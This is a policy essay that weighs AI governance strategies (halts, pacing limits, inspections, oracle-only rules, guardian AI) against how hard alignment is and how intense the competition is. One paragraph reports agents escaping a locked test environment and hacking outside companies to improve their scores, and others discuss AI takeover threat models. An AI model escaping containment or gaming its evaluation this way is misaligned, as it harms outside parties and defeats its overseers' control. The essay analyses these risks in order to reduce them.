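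The history of Anthropic's policy gives this objection some support. The company gave up its unconditional promise because of a situation that had not arisen but looked likely. Competitors can see from the new policy that Anthropic does not expect others to hold back, which gives them another reason not to hold back themselves. Amodei's case against a pause similarly assumes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which matters only if they would otherwise try.

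The best reply is that companies face commercial pressure whether or not anyone calls the contest a race. Customers buy the better model, and investors reward the company that sells it. That pressure was enough for Google DeepMind to release four models in seven weeks, without any theory about China. A company that stops believing in the race still loses business to those that keep competing. Expecting the worst of rivals is also sometimes reasonable, because a developer that wrongly trusts them may have no chance to recover.

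This reply is stronger for companies than for governments. Companies can see what their rivals sell, so they correct their beliefs about the competition every few weeks. A government has to guess at another government's secret plans, and may rely on confident claims instead of evidence for years. In a stag hunt, where each side would hold back if it expected the other to, such claims are enough to start a race that neither side wanted.

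## Which strategies follow from each claim?

A treaty to stop AI development would sacrifice a lot for little benefit if safe systems are easy to build and companies are willing to build them. A research institute with no power over companies would achieve little if they ignore the methods it discovers. Many disputes over AI policy start from disagreement about how hard safety is and how strong the pressure is to neglect it.

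### Hard, with little pressure: do the research first

If alignment is hard but nobody is in a hurry, researchers can try to solve it before anyone builds a dangerous system. They can wait without falling behind a rival, but they still have to decide when to wait and how to tell whether they have solved it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet deceive people significantly or act coherently as agents. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models. If slowing down gave developers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, and they used that time for alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei does not think competitive pressure is weak, but anyone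 who wants research to come first needs to explain, as he does, what researchers would do with the time.

One of the arguments against slowing down that Grace collected in 2022 takes this reasoning further. If safety work is most useful just before a dangerous system arrives, developers should get as close to such a system as they can and then stop. With little competitive pressure, they would at least be able to stop. But they could still misjudge how close they were, and honest mistakes of that kind are what typically cause failure in this world.

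Waiting also harms people. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved. Delaying an AI that could cure diseases would raise the same problem on a larger scale, so even a developer in no hurry has a reason to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to stop waiting.

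### Easy, with strong pressure: cheap methods, standards and enforcement

If a safe method exists and companies are tempted to skip it, researchers can help most by making it more competitive. Christiano thinks society could probably handle a 10% gap between safe and unsafe systems, but not a tenfold one, which is a reason to aim for safe systems that are almost as competitive as unsafe ones. Governments can deal with the remaining gap by requiring everyone to use the method, so that no company loses business by being careful.

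A rule works only if breaking it costs a company more than it saves. Suppose that skipping a safety method saves a company $900 million and that inspectors catch 30% of the companies that skip it. The fine has to exceed $3 billion ($900 million ÷ 0.3). If the inspectors work inside the company and catch 90%, a fine of just over $1 billion is enough. This is one argument for what Amodei calls *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with the same access as employees. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

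The threat of a fine can't deter a company from risking a catastrophe if nobody would be left to enforce the fine. Inspectors therefore have to act before the company releases a dangerous model, or before it trains the model if the model could do harm inside the company.

Grace offers evidence that societies can restrain technologies even when somebody would gain from them. As far as she knows, no treaty stops countries from cloning people or editing their genes, yet hardly anyone does either. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a country that refuses to clone people loses little if its neighbour goes ahead, whereas an AI company that holds back can lose its customers to a better model within weeks.

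### Hard, with strong pressure: an international halt

Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody is close to knowing how to align a superintelligence and that developers will build one anyway. If both claims are true, better alignment methods would arrive too late, and standards could not require developers to use a reliable method because none would exist. They conclude that governments must stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, because a single project anywhere could kill everyone.

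In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published a draft agreement for such a halt, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and put smaller ones under supervision. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in one place would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

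The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, since better algorithms would gradually make a limit on computing alone ineffective. If a dangerous system needed 100 times the permitted amount of computing today and that requirement halved every year, the requirement would fall below the limit in less than seven years.

The drafters accept that a halt would delay useful technology, give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also see some danger that a halt would help authoritarian governments, but they think the present course is worse in that respect too.

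A less detailed proposal has much wider support. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed a 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely. The letter does not specify how governments would enforce it.

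Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the benefits of AI, does not want authoritarian states to build it first, and believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore partly technical, and evidence that alignment is very hard ought to move him towards their position. But they want all developers to stop, so a halt by Anthropic alone would not satisfy them.

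Grace attributes another objection to the blogger Scott Alexander: campaigns to slow AI mostly slow the United States and its more careful companies, which lets reckless developers build advanced AI first. This is a good argument against voluntary restraint by a few people. It is weaker against an agreement that also binds the reckless developers, although such an agreement is much harder to reach. Grace replies that people who call a treaty hopelessly ambitious are often willing to try to design a godlike machine, and that they should judge both projects by the same standard.

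### Easy, with little pressure: ordinary regulation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a very different view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant, but they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They argue that AI spreads slowly, because people and organisations take time to change how they work, and that this leaves time to control it by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

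"AI as Normal Technology" recommends *resilience*, the ability to cope with harms that nobody foresaw, rather than keeping powerful AI in a few hands. It predicts that competitive races will differ between industries, so each industry's regulators can deal with them. Self-driving cars offer some support for this view. Uber and General Motors both abandoned robotaxi projects after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo continued to expand.

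Resilience works less well against an intelligent opponent. Dynomight imagines dividing humanity into isolated groups of five million people to contain artificial viruses, but points out that a clever AI would make a virus that birds can carry. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this argument assumes the kind of superintelligence whose likelihood they dispute.

The events of 2026 are some evidence against the view that AI is a normal technology, but they aren't decisive. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to improve their scores, so existing controls had failed. But no one died, and OpenAI responded largely by improving security, as people do with normal technologies.

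David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, also prefers existing legal tools. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he described fear of AI as "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline developers. European liability rules of this kind take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability works for harms that a company can pay for. It gives much less protection if a single accident could cost more than the company is worth, or leave no one to sue.

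### Oracles and a rule that inspectors can check

Steve Byrnes argued in 2019 that limiting advanced AI to oracles would make coordination easier. Critics had said that a ban on agents would be too hard to maintain. Byrnes replied that however good safe AI becomes, somebody will always be able to gain by building a more powerful and less safe version. He thought that people would have to agree to stop somewhere, and that oracles were a good place to stop because they could already provide most of the benefits, including new technology and better advice.

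He gave two reasons why that stopping point would be easier to defend than a later one:

- **The rule is simple.** He proposed that "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." Outside inspectors would have at least a chance of checking this. A rule that allowed agents but required them to have only a small impact on the world would leave endless room for argument about how small is small enough.
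- **The barrier is higher.** A rogue employee might turn a safe agent into a dangerous one by removing its self-restraint and its need for permission. Turning an oracle into an agent would probably take more work, though Byrnes did not expect the barrier to be very high.

Byrnes assumed an honest oracle, and he claimed only that his rule would be easier to enforce than the alternatives. He didn't want to ban simpler robots and automated systems, though he admitted he was unsure where to draw the line.

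One reply challenged the line by arguing that a company that has improved its automated systems for years will insist that the next upgrade is still narrow AI, especially if a competitor would benefit from its restraint. The commenter also pointed out that people can remain formally in charge while making little difference, for instance by approving whatever appears on the screen. Byrnes accepted that it would not matter which of two agreements was easier if both were impossible.

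Another commenter thought that agents would always outperform people advised by oracles, so the arrangement could not last. A third suggested controlling computer chips instead, because they come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. That commenter also warned that chips could pile up under the restrictions, and that someone could use them all at once if the restrictions failed.

Byrnes added a note in 2022 saying that the post was old, contained some errors and was "certainly not reflective of my current thinking". The note is a reason not to cite him as a supporter, but it does not identify the errors, so it does not show which of his arguments fail. The adoption of AI agents has weakened the proposal more than the note does. In 2019 a screen-only rule would have prevented products that did not yet exist, but in 2026 it would take agents away from companies that rely on them.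 A government could still apply the rule only to systems above some level of ability. If designs such as Scientist AI work, it would also have a safe kind of system to permit.

### Racing to keep a careful developer ahead

If someone will inevitably build a superintelligence, and the outcome depends on how careful the first developer to do so is, then the most careful developer should try to be first. Refusing to compete would leave the outcome to someone less careful. This reasoning appeals to companies and to governments that distrust their rivals.

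Trying to have a careful developer win the race makes sense only if both claims are true within limits. Competitive pressure must be strong enough that rivals will not stop. Safety must be hard enough that a careless winner would probably fail, yet easy enough for a careful one to succeed before its lead runs out. In the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Parekh (2026) summarises Amodei's November essay, which estimates that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Neither lead is long enough if alignment takes ten years. If it takes a week, a rival can do it too, and the careful developer's victory matters only if the rival would not bother.

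The leader also has to use its lead for safety work. Suppose a company is nine months ahead and needs six months of safety work. If it stops for six months, it finishes with three months to spare. If shareholders or fear of the rival persuade it to stop for only three, it switches on a system with half the safety work undone, despite its reputation for caution. Someone who defends racing should therefore be able to say what would make the leader stop, and who could check that it had.

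Racing can also shrink the lead it is supposed to create, since being ahead speeds up the whole field, as Amodei admits. He insists that his strategy "does not mean rushing to build safe AI" and is meant to show other companies that responsible practices are possible. A company can set that example without coming first, though he thinks it then has less influence.

### An AI that guards against other AIs

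Even if the developer that wins the race is careful, the next one to build a system may not be. One possible answer is a guardian AI, which would be harmless itself and would protect people from every dangerous AI that came later. This strategy appeals to those who think people will never coordinate well enough to prevent unsafe systems.

Dynomight objects that the usual ways of making an AI safe would make it a poor guardian:

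- An AI with limited abilities would be outsmarted by an unlimited one.
- An AI that only follows orders would lose to one that pursues goals independently.
- An oracle could not beat an agent even at the video game StarCraft.
- An AI sealed off from the world could not stop another from stealing nuclear launch codes.

A guardian would therefore need great freedom, perhaps including control of weapons and permission to release its own viruses against artificial plagues. People might try to keep it safe in other ways, such as inspecting its thinking. But if those methods made it slower or less intelligent, it could still lose to an AI without them. Dynomight sees three ways to avoid this: the guardian could forbid anyone else to build an AI, it could have too large a head start for anyone to catch up, or safety could turn out not to reduce effectiveness at all.

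The objection is weaker if the guardian has far more resources than its opponents. Suppose safety measures make it a tenth as effective per unit of computing power, and strength is effectiveness multiplied by computing power. The guardian would still be stronger than any rival with less than a tenth of its computing power. A government that controlled most of the world's chips might achieve that. But attack and defence are rarely so evenly matched, and a guardian that has to protect every reservoir and power station may need a much larger advantage, because an attacker has to hit only one.

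A guardian this powerful would also put its owners, or the guardian itself, in control of everyone else. Building it requires aligning an AI at the level of capability where failure is worst, so the plan offers little to someone who thinks alignment is very hard.

People already use AI for defence in a more modest way. According to Parekh, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its models for much of the search. This kind of defence can coexist with laws and human control, and its failures do less damage. It protects against careless or malicious use of today's systems, but nobody has shown that it would hold against a superintelligence.

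### The pacing proposals of 2026

Most proposals made in 2026 aim for something between ordinary regulation and a halt. Their supporters call this *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes their request that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They did not ask for an immediate one. The letter describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. On technical difficulty, its signatories agree only that there is a real risk that AI will advance beyond people's ability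 to understand or control it. Someone unsure how hard alignment is can therefore sign it, because the tools for a slowdown are worth having even if they are never used.

In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), three state lawmakers who had led the passage of AI safety laws urged AI companies to coordinate among themselves. They called such initiatives probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei points out that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

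Amodei's own plan of November 2026 has five parts. All of them would apply only to companies at or near the front:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a leading model or using it internally.
2. Governments or licensed testers examine the models and can block both releases and training.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
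5. Companies may not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of ability without matching progress in safety and security.

The plan assumes that competitive pressure is strong but that law can restrain it, at least in democracies, while chip export controls hold China back. It also assumes that alignment is hard enough to need more time, but not so hard that a few more years wouldn't help.

The waiting period allows a rough check on that last assumption. The mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that once AI is improving itself, it will take six more generations of models to reach a critical level, an assumption he calls optimistic. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days each time. Six such waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he thinks would help. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days. Both totals overstate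 the delay, because a company can continue its research with older models while it waits.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Amodei's proposed slowdown hopelessly inadequate. He compares developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, even 50 would be too fast, and Amodei is offering 85. The comparison is persuasive if alignment is hard (the edge is near) and tests are unreliable (the fog will not lift). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's wait could grow over time.

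In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They present the limits as a way to keep people in charge while continuing to build smarter AI. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grow.

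A limit of this kind delays developers more when alignment is harder. They would pass each limit quickly if alignment turned out to be easy, but if it turned out to be impossible, the limit would become a halt because no one could demonstrate adequate safeguards. The approach works only if the demonstration is sound and someone independent judges it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

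Their suggested measure of ability is *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit based on it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions. A limit meant to make AI safer would then favour the kind of training that most often produces unwanted goals.

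The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the American Congress, would turn several of these ideas into law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the government would place evaluators inside AI companies and could block dangerous models or limit how fast abilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintentional harm their models did to third parties. The draft relies on officials being able to recognise a dangerous model and having enough time to act. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but Amodei worried in September that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

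Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The plan exempts companies far from the frontier, which answers the most common version of the charge, that big companies want rules only they can afford. It doesn't answer another version, that if everyone has to wait equally long, the current ranking of companies is likely to last, with Anthropic near the top.

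Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion but treats a company's self-interest as a reason for stronger public control, whereas Sacks treats it as a reason for less government approval. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, notes that Amodei's company is currently winning, and doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Neither inference shows whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a rule that everyone needs.

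### Planning for both claims at once

Few people are certain which world they live in, so some writers have tried to plan for more than one. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky classified strategies by how many people have to cooperate:

- **Local** strategies need one group with enough talent, money and determination.
- **Majoritarian** strategies need most members of some large group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments.
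- **Unanimous** strategies need everybody, because a few defectors can ruin them.

He considered unanimous strategies unworkable and thought majoritarian ones could sometimes succeed after decades of effort. That left local strategies, which make sense if the main obstacle is technical and the first success can protect everyone else. He now supports a halt, which would seem to need unanimity because one secret project could defeat it. MIRI's draft is meant to make the halt majoritarian by having participating countries monitor the chip supply and act against countries that refuse to join.

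Carlsmith's *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025) instead divides the work by ability. *Safety progress* is the ability to make more capable AI safe, *risk evaluation* is the ability to tell how dangerous a step would be, and *capability restraint* is the ability to hold back when a step is too dangerous. An airline similarly has to obtain safe aircraft, find out when one has a fault, and ground it even at the busiest time of year.

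In the earlier formula for risk, safety progress lowers the chance that nobody finds a safe method in time, and restraint lowers the chance that someone builds an unsafe system. Risk evaluation supports both, although the formula has no separate term for it. Researchers cannot fix a fault they have not noticed, and governments are unlikely to restrain a profitable industry without evidence of danger. Strength in one ability can also make up for weakness in another. For example, safety research can be much less brilliant if a society can stop AI development for twenty years rather than two months.

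Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks how much people in power are willing to do. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes four levels:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries that reach a strong international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The American government, which helps its companies gain a lead | One to three years |
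| C | The leading company, without much help from government | A lead of two to nine months |
| D | Some 10 to 30 concerned employees at a company that does not take the danger very seriously | Whatever they can obtain from their employer |

If alignment takes five years, only Plan A provides enough time. If it takes six months, Plan B provides more than enough time and Plan C might succeed. Under Plan D, research has to be cheap and quick enough for an employer indifferent to safety to accept. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave up weeks for safety, which is more than Plan D assumes but less than the shortest lead in Plan C.

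Someone who cannot tell which world they are in would choose differently under each of the three schemes. Under Yudkowsky's, they would favour whatever needs the fewest people. Under Carlsmith's, they would focus on the weakest of the three abilities, and under Greenblatt's, they would prepare a plan for each level of political will. RAND researchers reached a conclusion similar to Greenblatt's in a paper on American strategy, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. Because so much is unknown, they advise the government to act now to keep its options open, for example by developing ways to verify agreements it may never sign.

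The table below compares the main measures across the four worlds.

| Measure | Hard, little pressure | Easy, strong pressure | Hard, strong pressure | Easy, little pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | The main remedy | Helps by making safe methods cheaper | Needs more time than the race allows | Adds little to ordinary testing |
| Standards with inspections before release | Catch some honest mistakes | The main remedy | Help only if inspectors can recognise an unsafe system | Modest benefit |
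| Limits that rise with proof of safety | Help if the proof is sound | Rise quickly and keep out careless builders | Amount to a halt until someone has the proof | Little effect |
| International halt | More than the situation needs | Gives up benefits that standards could make safe | The main remedy | A large loss for little gain |
| Product liability and ordinary rules | Too late for a fatal mistake | Help with harms that companies can pay for | Too late for a fatal mistake | The main remedy |
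| Screen-only rule | Helps if someone can build an honest oracle | Makes cheating easier to detect | Helps only with an honest oracle and wide enforcement | Forbids useful agents for little gain |
| Racing to keep a careful developer ahead | Creates pressure where there was little | Helps if the winner can restrain the others | Fails if safety takes longer than the lead | Unnecessary |
| Guardian AI | Adds danger with few rivals to guard against | Could restrain careless builders but concentrates power | Requires the alignment that nobody has achieved | Unnecessary |
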